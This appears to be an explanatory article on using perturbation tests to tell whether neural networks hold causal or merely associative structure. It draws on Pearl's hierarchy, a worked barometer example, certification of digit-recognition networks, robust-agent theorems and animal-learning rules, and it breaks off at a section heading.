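# Perturbation tests for causal structure in neural networks

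## Association, causal structure and the idea of a perturbation test

A perturbation test compares the behaviour of a system before and after a controlled change to its inputs, its task, its environment or its internal states. A neural network may predict well because it has stored which things tend to occur together, or because it represents what causes what and works out its predictions from that. Both kinds of network can give the same answers on data like their training data, so a high score on such data doesn't show which kind a network is. Researchers therefore use perturbations to create cases where the answers should differ. Much of the reasoning behind these tests comes from philosophy, statistics and the psychology of animal learning, and both philosophers and psychologists have used the example of a barometer to explain it.

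### Seeing a low needle and forcing one

A barometer's needle drops before a storm, but the needle has no effect on the weather. Low atmospheric pressure causes both the drop and the storm. Suppose that pressure is low on 30% of days. The barometer reads low on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, and storms follow on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. In this example, among days with the same pressure, the barometer's reading is independent of whether a storm follows.

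Suppose that pressure is low on 300 of 1,000 days, and that the needle reads low on 270 of those. It also reads low by mistake on 70 of the other 700 days, which makes 340 low readings. Storms follow 216 of the 270 correct low readings and 7 of the 70 mistaken ones, 223 in all. The needle therefore predicts storms well, since the probability of a storm is 223/340, about 0.66, after a low reading and 87/660, about 0.13, after a high one.

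Now suppose somebody opens the barometer's case every morning and pushes the needle to low. The needle reads low on all 1,000 days, but the weather doesn't change, with 240 storms on the low-pressure days and 70 on the rest. The probability of a storm given a forced low reading is therefore 0.31, the rate of storms on all days. Sawa and Kurihara (2014), in *The effect of temporal information among events on Bayesian causal inference*, use the barometer to introduce their work on rats, and they note that simple associative accounts of learning cannot distinguish the observed change from the forced one. A learner that has stored only "low needle, then a storm two times in three" has no information that would lower its estimate to 0.31.

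### Structural causal models and three levels of question

The standard notation for this difference comes largely from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a structural causal model by four ingredients: background variables that the model does not explain, variables that it does explain, a function that computes each explained variable from its direct causes and its background noise, and a probability distribution over the background variables. For the barometer the functions are:

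- Pressure: A ← low if U_A < 0.3, otherwise high
- Needle: B ← the same as A if U_B < 0.9, otherwise the opposite
- Storm: S ← yes if U_S < 0.8 when A is low, or if U_S < 0.1 when A is high

The three U terms are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 that represent everything the model leaves out. The arrow means assignment. Pressure sets the needle's position, and the first line gives the needle no effect on the pressure.

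An intervention, written do(B = low), deletes the needle's line and puts B ← low in its place. The other lines stay. The two storm probabilities then come from two nearly identical sums:

P(S | B = low) = 0.79 × 0.8 + 0.21 × 0.1 ≈ 0.66

P(S | do(B = low)) = 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.31

Storms depend on air pressure in the same way whether we read the barometer or push its needle. Only the probability we assign to low pressure differs, because the needle's position is not evidence about the air pressure when we have set it ourselves.

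An association can differ from the causal effect in direction as well as in size. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented population in which doctors mostly give a drug to patients with a certain symptom, and only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop that symptom. Of the patients who took the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who did not. But giving the drug to everybody would lower the survival rate to 25%, from 40% if nobody received it.

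Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association (what can I infer about Y from seeing X?), intervention (what happens to Y if I do X?) and counterfactuals (what would have happened to Y in this same case, had X been different?). To answer a counterfactual, one keeps the noise terms as they were in that case, replaces the equation for X, and recomputes the rest. Suppose that on Tuesday the needle read low and a storm came. If somebody had held the needle high, the storm would still have come, with probability 1, because the needle does not appear in the equation for the storm. The probability of a storm when the needle is high is thus 0.13 if someone sees it high, 0.31 if someone forces it high, and 1 if someone imagines it high on a day that in fact had a storm.

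Papineau (1978) made the same point against theories that reduce causation to regular succession. A drop in pressure precedes both a falling barometer and the condensation of water vapour, and rain regularly follows both. There would have been no rain without the condensation, but it would still have rained if the barometer had not fallen. Regularity alone therefore does not distinguish an intermediate cause of the rain from a side effect of the pressure drop.

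Counterfactuals require the full functions, including the noise. For example, we can ask how likely Tuesday's storm, which came at low pressure, would have been at high pressure. In the storm line above, a storm at low pressure means that U_S was below 0.8, and a storm at high pressure requires U_S to be below 0.1, so the probability is one in eight. If low and high pressure instead had separate, independent noise terms, the probability would be one in ten, although the model's predictions for every observation and intervention would stay the same. No experiment can check such an answer directly. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of patients who died untreated, who can't be brought back and given the drug.

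### What the two hypotheses predict

An associative learner predicts from the co-occurrences it has experienced and does not represent causal direction or mechanism. After training on ordinary days, it outputs 0.66 for a low needle, regardless of what moved the needle. When the world changes, it keeps producing the old output until it has seen enough new days to correct its counts.

An organised causal representation is an internal state that stands for causes and effects, that the system reuses across tasks, and that changes as the causal rules require when one part is altered. The last condition is the hardest to meet. If the climate shifts so that pressure is low on 60% of days, the right answer rises from 0.66 to 0.75 when the needle is seen to be low, and from 0.31 to 0.52 when it is forced low. A system with a causal representation of the barometer needs only this one new number to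 update both answers, while an associative learner has to collect new days of data for each. The textbook chapter *Generalization, geometry, and causality* describes this view of causality as invariance under intervention, meaning that the causal relation is whatever stays the same while other things change, which here is the 80% and the 10%.

Real systems can fall between pure association and a full causal model. A network might represent that air pressure moves a barometer's needle but have the wrong strength for that effect, or it might have a sound causal model of barometers but only associations about medicine.

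The word "associative" is confusing because people use it to describe how a system learns, what it stores, and how it behaves on a task. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, the best-known associative learning rule in psychology, adjusts associations according to errors in prediction. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, also makes small corrections to reduce error. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) argues that the success of gradient descent vindicates a modest associationism about learning, but he is clear that the systems it produces need not be associative themselves. So we can't infer what a network contains from the fact that it learned by predicting the next word and making small corrections.

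Associative content is narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* describes an associative structure as a bare link between thoughts, such as those of salt and pepper. Activating one thought activates the other, but the link doesn't specify how salt and pepper are related. Two features of these links matter for testing. Other things being equal, they run in both directions, whereas causation does not, and they weaken only through new experience, not through argument. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk still feels queasy at the smell of it after learning that somebody had poisoned that particular plate. Associative learning can also produce propositional beliefs. A child whose father always cooks on coming home may acquire a bare link between father and dinner, or may come to believe that if he is home, dinner will be ready soon. Unlike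 the link, that belief can be corrected by telling the child it is false.

Associative behaviour on one task is the weakest of these notions, because somebody who understands barometers perfectly will also answer 0.66 on an ordinary day. Conversely, success that looks causal may have a simpler explanation. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) describes how researchers in the associative tradition aimed to show that animals could pass seemingly causal tests by tracking the relevant associations, with no notion of causality. Some results were hard to explain this way. For instance, animals revise their estimate of a cue that is absent, but the usual associative models change an association only when its cue is present. Theorists extended the models to cover such results, after which it was no longer obvious that the models were associative. Defining each hypothesis by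 what it predicts under change avoids most of this dispute.

### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

A structure-preserving perturbation does not change the causal relations, so the right answer stays the same. Repainting the dial, calling the instrument a "glass", or moving it from a harbour office to a farmhouse with the same weather should leave the answers at 0.66 and 0.31. If the answers change, the system was relying on something that accompanied the right answer in training without determining it, which researchers call a shortcut. *Generalization, geometry, and causality* gives a standard example from image recognition. Cows in photographs mostly stand in pastures, so networks learn to use the grass and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

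Shortcuts are not a sign of poor training. The chapter works through a small example in which a quantity s has a cause x_a and an effect x_b, all with Gaussian noise, and the learner has to estimate s from the other two. The estimate with the smallest error puts this weight on the effect:

σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_b²)

Here σ_s is the noise in s and σ_b is the noise in its effect, and the rest of the weight goes to the cause. With σ_s = 1 and σ_b = 0.5, the effect gets a weight of 0.8 and the cause 0.2. An optimal learner therefore gives most of the weight to the effect in this case, and would give it more if the effect were less noisy. This does no harm until something other than s sets the effect.

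A structure-changing perturbation alters a causal relation, and with it the right answer, in a known way. Suppose a repairman wires the dial backwards, so that the needle now reads low on 10% of low-pressure days and on 90% of the others. Seeing a low needle should now give 0.13 instead of 0.66, but forcing the needle low should still give 0.31, since the wiring does not affect the weather. The system has to learn about the repair from a description or a few new readings. Otherwise, even a system that reasons correctly about causes would still answer 0.66, and its error would show only that it did not know about the repair.

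Neither family is enough alone. A machine that prints 0.31 for every input passes every structure-preserving test, and it also responds correctly when the needle is forced. A milder version of the problem arises when a system scores near chance before the perturbation. Its score then has little room to fall (a floor effect), so stability means little.

Structure-changing tests have the opposite weakness. A system that reacts to any alteration will change its answer whether the dial runs backwards or is merely painted green. Animal experiments can have a physical version of this problem. In some, a rat presses a lever that sets off a tone it has learned to connect with sugar water, and it then pokes its nose into the feeder less often than a rat that only hears the tone. One interpretation is that the first rat attributes the tone to its own action and so doesn't take it as a sign of sugar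 water. But Sawa and Kurihara report a simpler proposal, that a rat cannot press a lever and poke its nose into a feeder at once.

The families constrain each other. The answer should stay the same under the green paint and change under the rewiring, specifically to 0.13. The rewired dial also has its own control, because the forced-needle answer must stay the same while the seen-needle answer drops. A model that ignores every change or reacts to any change is unlikely to produce this pattern.

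### How association alone can reach 0.31

A learner can correctly predict the chance of a storm after a forced needle reading if it has seen such readings before. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 ordinary days, it has observed another 200 on which a hand visibly pushed the needle to low. Storms came on 62 of those days, the usual 31%. A learner that pools all low readings has 285 storms in 540 readings and estimates the chance of a storm at 0.53, which is wrong for both forced and unforced readings. A learner that also registers the hand keeps two counts, 223 storms in 340 low readings without it and 62 in 200 with it. For a forced needle, it takes its estimate of 0.31 from the second count and represents nothing about pressure or the direction of causation.

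Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, adds a regime indicator to each problem, a variable that records whether a value arose naturally or was imposed. If the probability of the outcome given the value is the same under every regime, observation can replace an experiment. The barometer doesn't meet this condition, because the probability given a low needle is 0.66 under one regime and 0.31 under the other. Dawid treats the indicator as a choice and gives it no probability distribution. In a log of past days, however, the indicator is another column, and a learner can condition on it as it does on the others.

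A correct answer about an intervention is evidence of causal representation only to the extent that the system has not already encountered similar interventions. This is the main difficulty in interpreting perturbation tests.

The usual remedy is to test the learner on cases it has no data for. If someone pushes the needle to high, which the learner has never seen anyone do, the causal answer is still 0.31. A learner that combines its cues by multiplying odds has learned that a hand on the needle cuts the odds of a storm to about a quarter of what they would otherwise be. It applies the same cut to the already low odds of a storm under a high needle and gets about 0.03. A more sophisticated associative learner might have learned to ignore the needle whenever a hand is near it, and would answer 0.31. But if we then tell both systems that pressure will be low on 60% of days from now on, and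 ask about the forced needle before any new storms have come in, the causal answer is 0.52 and the stored one is still 0.31. An associative account can be patched for this too, but each patch adds another rule. Once the rules together do everything a causal model does, across tasks and after changes, refusing to call them a causal model seems mostly a matter of taste.

The difficulty is worse for language models, because their training text describes the results of interventions. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) points out that one can learn that altitude lowers temperature either from measurements taken in many towns or from an encyclopedia article that states it. Text is full of such causal facts, and a model can learn which of them go with which questions. The paper concludes that language models cannot be causal and that they are reciting when they answer causal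 questions correctly. This conclusion is stronger than the argument supports, because the paper's own formal criterion counts a model as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional fact, regardless of where that fact came from. The experiments also concern the models of 2023. Still, recitation remains a serious alternative explanation for any correct answer to a familiar question. The barometer example is therefore a poor test item for a model trained on the writing of philosophers and psychologists, who have used it for decades.

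### What can be changed, and what should follow

One way around the problem of familiar text is to change the network itself rather than the questions it is asked. The simplest way to study internal states is to train a separate program to read some quantity off them, which shows that the information is present but not whether the network uses it. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) instead alters the internal representations directly and lets the model produce the result, so any effect of the alteration reveals something the model's behaviour depends on. *Perturbation* (2026) trains a language model on a single corrupted example and traces where the corruption spreads, on the assumption that if the model represents some abstraction, the corruption should spread only to other examples that involve it. The paper finds rich linguistic structure in trained models and none in untrained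 ones. The same logic fits the requirement that a causal representation be reused across tasks, but corruption can also spread between examples that merely look alike.

The table sets out the predictions for a system that learned from ordinary, untampered days and knows about each change to the instrument.

| What changes | Example | Associative learner | Organised causal representation |
|---|---|---|---|
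| Wording | "Barometer" becomes "glass" or an invented word | Answers drift as the familiar words disappear | 0.66 for a seen low needle, 0.31 for a forced one, as before |
| Environment | The instrument moves to a farmhouse with the same weather | Answers drift if the old room had become a cue | Both answers as before |
| Causal rule | A repairman wires the dial backwards | A seen low needle still gives 0.66 until new days correct it | A seen low needle gives 0.13 at once; a forced one still gives 0.31 |
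| Task | After training on forecasts, the system advises whether to hold the needle high to protect a regatta | Advises it, expecting storms at 0.13 | Finds no benefit: 0.31 either way |
| Internal state | An experimenter overwrites the state that stands for pressure | Only answers that use the same stored link move | Forecasts of the storm and of an untouched needle move together; a forced needle stays where it is |

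## What theory says perturbations can and cannot show

Pearl distinguishes three levels of question: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Answers at one level usually don't settle all the questions at the next. For example, we cannot determine from an ordinary weather log what would happen if somebody pushed a barometer's needle. Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their causal hierarchy theorem that even complete knowledge of one level, with unlimited data, almost never determines all the answers at the next. "Almost never" means that a structural causal model drawn at random has zero probability of having observational data that determine all its interventional answers.

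### Two mechanisms behind one log

Suppose the log in the barometer example records the pressure as well as the needle and the storms. The natural explanation is that pressure moves the needle and also brings the storms. A second model, though physically absurd, generates the same frequencies for every combination of pressure, needle and storm. In this model, the needle drops at random on 34% of days. The needle then sets the pressure, which is low on 79% of low-needle days and 5% of the others, and the pressure brings storms exactly as in the first model.

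The two models are observationally equivalent, meaning that they agree on all data the ordinary regime can produce, so more ordinary days of data would not help us choose between them. But if somebody forces the needle low, the probability of a storm is 0.31 in the natural model and 0.66 in the absurd one. Pushing the needle for a few weeks would therefore help us choose, as would an assumption from outside the log, such as that needles do not move the atmosphere.

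### Learning by prediction from records of interventions

The theorem that the first level does not determine the second limits what anyone can infer, by any method, from data in which nobody intervened. Language models learn by predicting text, but this does not confine them to association, because the text can include the results of interventions. If the log includes days on which someone pushed the needle, a network trained only to predict the next entry can learn that storms follow 31% of pushes.

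*Counterfactual World Models* (2026), a paper about networks that predict the results of actions, gives two conditions under which ordinary prediction from logged actions recovers the average effect of imposing an action. The log must cover the actions in all the relevant situations, and whoever chose the actions must not have relied on information about the outcome that the network lacks. Suppose a harbour keeper pushes the needle low only on days when he can feel the pressure falling, and the log omits the pressure. Storms follow 80% of his pushes, so the network learns a storm probability of 0.8 for a forced needle, which is further from the truth than the 0.66 it would have learned from ordinary days.

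Text describes many interventions, in reports of clinical trials, repair manuals, recipes and accounts of people fixing their software, so the theorem doesn't show that a language model is confined to associations. But the model may still not have learned more than associations, because text probably meets the two conditions badly. People write up surprising results more often than dull ones, and they often leave out why they acted as they did. The model could also have stored the reported results one by one, which is the recitation that worries Zečević and colleagues.

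### The error that more data cannot remove

In machine learning, the problem of the two barometers is called underspecification (D'Amour et al., 2022). Many networks can fit the same training data and score equally well on held-out data, yet rely on different mechanisms and behave differently when conditions change. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) work out how much error underspecification must cause and how many interventions are needed to remove it.

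Each candidate is a complete explanation of one observed case, consisting of a structural causal model and the values of the noise terms that produced the case. An intervention has a cost, which rises with how far it departs from what was observed. The separation cost of two candidates is the lowest cost of any intervention for which their predictions differ, so no intervention below that cost can distinguish them.

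Each mechanism can be written as a table with one row for every combination of its causes, and the surplus candidates come from the rows that observations leave empty. More data will fill the rows that are empty only because the dataset is small, but the rest will stay empty because the ordinary regime never produces those combinations. If every entry is a yes or a no and ten rows stay empty, 1,024 candidates fit the data perfectly, and no held-out test from the same regime can tell them apart.

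This gives a lower bound on error. Measure the disagreement between two candidates by the share of allowed interventions on which they give different answers. Then for any learner that only observes:

worst-case expected error ≥ ½ × the largest disagreement between two candidates that fit the data

The learner receives the same data whichever candidate is true, so it has to give the same answers in both cases. Wherever the candidates disagree, those answers are wrong about at least one of them. The two error rates therefore add up to at least the rate at which the candidates disagree, and the larger is at least half that rate. The same argument works for probabilities. Any estimate of the chance of a storm after the needle is forced low is off by at least 0.17 in one of the two barometer worlds, because the right answers are about 0.35 apart.

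### Choosing the intervention that separates

The remedy that Khanzadeh and colleagues propose is a procedure called Interventional Separation Selection:

1. Collect every candidate that fits the observations.
2. Find an intervention, within a fixed cost limit, on which at least two remaining candidates disagree. By default, take the cheapest.
3. Carry it out on the real system and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
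4. Repeat until no intervention within the limit separates any two survivors.

If the true system was among the candidates at the start, step 3 never removes it. At the end, all the survivors agree with one another on every intervention within the limit. Since the true system is one of them, they all agree with it, even on interventions that nobody has carried out. Khanzadeh and colleagues call this a certificate. An auditor can check the stopping condition without knowing which survivor is true, because the condition depends only on the survivors.

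The guarantee requires searching all the candidates, because one left out of a sample might disagree with the rest. Deciding whether a separating intervention exists within a given resource limit is NP-complete, so the work can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The number of interventions can still be small. With yes-or-no answers, telling 1,024 distinguishable candidates apart takes at least ten interventions in the worst case.

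This method suits neural networks better than the weather because the interventions have to alter the same case that the candidate explanations are about. An experimenter can give a network the same image again with one detail changed, but cannot rerun Tuesday's weather with the barometer needle held high.

### Coloured digits

The experiment uses images of three handwritten digits: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. A digit counts as large if it is 5 or more. A small pointer selects the left digit, a large pointer selects the right one, and the label is 1 if the selected digit is large. For instance, if the pointer is 7 and the right digit is 9, the label is 1. In the training images, large digits are close to red and small ones are close to green. A network can therefore label every training image correctly by using either the shapes or the colours.

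Khanzadeh and colleagues trained ordinary image networks on up to 60,000 such images, and the networks made no errors on held-out ones. The researchers then edited single digits, which broke the link between colour and size. The networks disagreed with the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, the same rate as a rule that reads only colour, so they had learned the shortcut completely. When one training digit in ten had a random colour, the error on edits fell to 3% with enough data, because the mismatched digits supplied examples for the rows of the table that never occur in the pure regime.

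The team then tried to certify what individual networks were reading, using networks in which a separate module reads each digit and passes on a single number. This design let a simple causal model match the network's parts exactly. Certifying one image took 13.6 interventions on average, for colour changes of up to half the green-to-red scale. Choosing edits at random, with the same stopping rule, took about eight times as many in total. On the 96% of images where the network's true mechanism was among the candidates, every certificate held when the team checked it against all the allowed interventions.

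Perturbation tests have two general limits. Each certificate covers only one image, so a certificate for one handwritten 7 does not apply to the next. Results also depend heavily on the size of the edits. For the networks that read colour, the shape-based model mispredicted only 6% of interventions up to half the colour scale, but 32% when the limit was doubled, which also allowed swapping a digit for one of the other size. Testing only small edits would have made the shape-based explanation look nearly right.

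### When every candidate is wrong

The certificate is valid only if one of the candidates is true, and the procedure can't detect when none of them is. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this with networks that contained a bypass. All the candidates assumed that the network chose between left and right using the number from its pointer module, but these networks used a second, separate reading of the pointer, so overwriting the number had no effect.

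When the researchers edited only the images, the certificates were correct, because the candidates could still describe the networks' behaviour. When the researchers also overwrote the pointer number, 97% of runs at the higher cost limit ended in a void certificate. This happened because the procedure tests only interventions for which the candidates predict different results, and all the candidates were wrong in the same way about what the pointer number does. Twenty further interventions chosen at random refuted 69% of the void certificates.

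The paper gives a formula for how many random checks are needed. If a certificate is wrong about a share ρ of the allowed interventions, then catching it with probability 1 − β takes about

ln(1/β) / ρ

checks. A detection rate of 69% with twenty checks is what one would expect if about 6% of interventions exposed the error, and reaching 95% would then take about 50. Well-chosen tests are efficient at deciding between explanations that somebody has thought of. For the rest, a tester needs some interventions that nobody chose for a reason.

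### What robust choices reveal

The results so far start from a list of candidate mechanisms. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead ask what must be true of an agent that keeps choosing well however the world changes. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition that to control an outcome when its causes are disturbed, an agent has to know how those causes affect it. If the causes of those causes are disturbed too, the agent also has to know about them, and so on upstream.

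In this setting, an agent sees some facts about its environment, makes one decision and receives a utility. Local interventions change the environment by replacing a variable's value according to a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting the value to a constant or flipping it. A mixture applies one such intervention with some probability and another otherwise. The agent knows which change has occurred. A policy is a rule for choosing decisions, and the agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy.

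Theorem 1 concerns agents with no regret. For almost all tasks of this kind, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of everything upstream of the utility. Theorem 2 extends this to agents whose regret never exceeds δ. Their policies determine an approximate causal model. Its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient to find low-regret policies.

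It may seem odd that mere choices could reveal exact probabilities. The trick is to find the point at which the agent changes its mind. Ceriscioli and Mohan, in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, a workshop paper from 2025, work through a small example. An agent chooses 0 or 1 and earns a point if its choice matches a variable A, which depends on another variable B. When B is 0, A is 0 with probability 0.7. The experimenter doesn't know this number but can see what the agent chooses. She announces that with probability q she will set B to 0 and let A follow, and that otherwise she will set A to 1 directly. The expected payoffs are:

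Choosing 0: 0.7q

Choosing 1: 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q

These are equal at q = 5/7, so an optimal agent chooses 1 below that value and 0 above it. The experimenter varies q and finds the switch at 5/7. She then replaces 0.7 with an unknown x and solves for x = 1/(2q) = 0.7. Next she repeats the procedure with B set to 1, mixing in an intervention that sets A to 0. The switch comes at 5/9, so A is now 1 with probability 0.9. Since setting B to 1 changed this probability from 0.7 to 0.9, B must be a cause of A. The general proof repeats this step further and further upstream.

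Suppose an agent bets on whether a storm will come, and somebody may force the barometer's needle low or high. If the agent understands barometers, its switching points give a storm probability of 0.31 whether the needle is forced low or high, so the recovered causal model correctly has no arrow from needle to storm. If the agent treats a forced needle like an ordinary reading, the same algebra gives 0.66 for low and 0.13 for high, and the recovered model wrongly shows the needle causing storms. The method returns a model for either agent, but the guarantee excludes the second one because it bets badly. When the needle is forced low, it bets on a storm and wins 31% of the time, whereas betting against a storm would win 69%.

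### The price of the theorem

The theorem assumes that the agent does well under every change in a very large set, including changes to variables it can't observe. A variable with two values has four local interventions, counting the one that leaves it alone, so ten such variables allow 4^10 combinations, just over a million, before counting mixtures of interventions. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have learned part of the causal model, but they do not prove how much.

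The experimenter must also know the variables, the utility function and the agent's policy under each change. The variables must include all common causes, and the best decision must depend on the circumstances, since otherwise an agent could choose optimally without knowing anything. The words "almost all" exclude finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies but never its average.

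The original proofs also assume that the agent's decision does not affect the part of the environment that matters for its utility. This fits a forecaster or an image classifier, but not a robot or a sprinkler that is rewarded for wetting the grass. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction and applies the result to sequential tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state. In the workshop version, the experimenter must already know part of the causal model, namely the graph immediately around the decision and the probabilities of the variables that the decision directly affects.

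### Changing the goal instead of the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that act over many steps. Here the environment stays the same and the goals change. Each goal can contain a sequence of up to n subgoals, and the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

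√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof again relies on a switch. Suppose a robot's push opens a door 70% of the time. The experimenter gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: start with action a and have the door open on at most k of 100 pushes, or start with action b and have it open on more than k. A competent robot starts with b when k is low and with a when k is high, and it switches near k = 70, so the experimenter can estimate the probability by varying k and observing only the robot's first move.

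The guarantee is weak for short tasks. When P is one half and the agent falls short of the best possible success rate by up to 10%, a depth of 51 subgoals gives an error of up to 0.11, and reducing that to 0.01 takes about 5,600 subgoals. The guarantee does not cover agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

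Their method did better in an experiment than the bound guarantees. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the state. The second extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can pursue them optimally by making one informed choice at the start and then acting at random until the required events happen,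 though it may not notice that it has reached its goal. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that saw every state as the same could be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities.

A world model in this sense also contains less information than a causal model. It gives the probability of the next state after each action, but when X and Y change in the same step, almost any such probabilities are consistent with either X causing Y or Y causing X. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changes to the environment takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. A system's success on many new tasks in an unchanged environment is therefore weaker evidence of causal structure than success after somebody has altered the environment.

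### Counterfactuals need a further assumption

All these methods recover at most the effects of interventions. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that counterfactuals remain undetermined for any network trained on factual transitions, which are records of a state, the action taken and the result. For example, consider a hidden disturbance U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In one world, actions a and b both give the outcome U. In another, a gives U but b gives 1 − U. Both actions produce uniformly distributed outcomes in both worlds, so records and experiments look the same in each. But if someone took action a and got 0.9, action b would have given 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second.

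The proof covers generative models with unlimited data and a perfect fit. Such a model can infer a hidden noise value from the outcome of one action and reuse it for another, but its training doesn't ensure that the value represents the same disturbance under both actions.

An assumption about the physics can fill the gap. The paper's main example is a boat that chooses a heading while an unseen current pushes it. If the engine and the current act as separate forces, then over a short time a change of heading shifts the boat by about the same amount whatever the current is. One can therefore estimate where the boat would have gone on another heading by adding the network's predicted difference between the two headings to where the boat actually went. On four simulated systems, the predictions originally explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, and this method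 raised that to 86–96% without retraining. It can fail when the disturbance multiplies the action, as a worn motor does, and when objects collide.

To grade a network's counterfactual answers, a tester therefore needs a source of correct answers other than factual data. In a simulator, she can replay the same disturbance with a different action. For a question in words about an ordinary event, the answer key depends on assumptions about the mechanism, so a network's answer may differ from the key because it reflects different assumptions.

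### From a recoverable model to a represented one

Richens and Everitt conclude, in strong terms, that a sufficiently robust agent must have learned a causal model of its environment. Their precise claim is that the agent's policy is informationally equivalent to such a model, meaning that anyone who has the policy can work out the model. This is a claim about inputs and outputs, so it would hold for a lookup table that lists every possible change to the weather and the barometer, with the best bet on a storm beside each. The experimenter could run her procedure on the table and recover the whole causal model. But nothing in the table stands for pressure, altering one entry leaves the others as they were, and the table can't be used to decide when to water a garden. The experimenter could use the recovered model for that, but she had to derive it from the table with her own algebra.

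So the table has no organised causal representation by the definition used here, although it satisfies the theorem perfectly. Richens and colleagues state this limit explicitly in their later paper. They prove that the policy encodes a world model but do not claim that the agent uses it, for instance to plan.

The best reply is that no real network could be such a table. A million combinations for ten variables is manageable, but thirty variables allow about 10^18, and mixtures make the number infinite. A network that handles changes absent from its training has to compute its answers, and a causal model is a compact way to do so. This seems a good reason to expect some causal structure inside very robust systems, but the argument is about storage and learning and is not part of the theorems. A network might also use a set of partial rules, each of which works for one family of changes. Distinguishing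 such a set from a causal model requires other evidence, such as whether the network reuses what it has learned on a new task, or what happens when an experimenter alters its internal states.

### From a finite test to the theorem's conditions

The theorems assume a limit on regret under every change, but a benchmark samples only a few changes. If a network answers 300 randomly chosen perturbed questions without a mistake, its error rate is probably below 1%, but only for questions drawn in the same way. It could still have maximal regret on one kind of change that the benchmark rarely or never includes, which would violate the theorems' assumption. The 20-state experiment suggests that good average performance may often be enough in practice, but it is limited evidence about language models, whose environment has no agreed list of variables.

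Failure is also hard to interpret. A correct causal model is sufficient for choosing well, so a network that is informed of a change and still chooses badly either lacks the model or fails to use it. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may have a correct model of its environment and still fail because it plans badly. A language model that gives the wrong answer about a rewired barometer may have made an arithmetic error. A tester can check this by asking for each step separately, or by setting a problem with the same arithmetic and no causal content.

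A finite test can eliminate particular rival explanations. If an associative rule predicts 0.66 for a forced needle and the network outputs 0.31, the network is not following that rule on that question. A good test therefore specifies the rivals in advance, uses changes for which they predict different outputs, and adds some random changes in case all the rivals are wrong. Khanzadeh and colleagues could go further and certify their digit networks because they could describe every candidate mathematically. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model, so each test rules out some explanations and leaves an unknown number of others.

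## Tests on animals and children, and the associative explanations of them

Psychologists ran into the problems of perturbation testing long before large language models existed. They could control what an animal had experienced, change one thing, and see whether its behaviour changed as a causal hypothesis predicted. It often did, but researchers then found an associative rule that predicted the same behaviour.

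### The Rescorla–Wagner rule and backward blocking

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published their rule in 1972. It describes how an animal learns that a cue, such as a light or a tone, predicts an outcome, such as food. Each cue has an associative strength, V. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = rate × (λ − total strength of the cues present)

Here λ is 1 if food came and 0 if it did not. The expression in brackets is the error in the animal's prediction, so learning stops once the cues together predict the food perfectly.

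Suppose that a light (A) and a tone (B) always come together, and food follows. With a learning rate of 0.2, both strengths rise to 0.2 after the first trial and 0.32 after the second, and they level off at 0.5 each. If the light then comes alone and food still follows, the light's strength climbs to 1, because 0.5 predicts only half of the food. The tone is absent, so the rule leaves its strength at 0.5.

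Once people have seen that the light alone brings food, they judge the tone less likely to bring it, an effect called backward blocking. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* describes the same effect in rats. The effect looks like causal reasoning, because the light can also account for the food on the earlier trials, which leaves less reason to think the tone caused it.

In 1994, Van Hamme and Wasserman showed that a small change to the rule can produce the effect. They gave a negative learning rate to cues that are absent when the learner has reason to expect them. For example, the rate might be 0.2 for a present cue and −0.1 for an absent one. On the first trial with the light alone, the error is 0.5, so the light rises to 0.6 and the tone falls to 0.45. On every later trial, the tone moves half as far as the light, in the opposite direction. The light gains 0.5 altogether,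 so the tone loses 0.25 and ends at 0.25.

The revised learner needs some way to register that the tone is missing, such as an association between the light and the tone, but it does not need to represent causes. Backward blocking alone is therefore poor evidence of causal reasoning. This matters for neural networks because their training methods share origins with associative models of learning. Rothschild quotes Rescorla's observation that the delta rule, an early method for training networks, is virtually identical to the rule Rescorla published with Wagner.

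### Rats that hear a tone and rats that produce it

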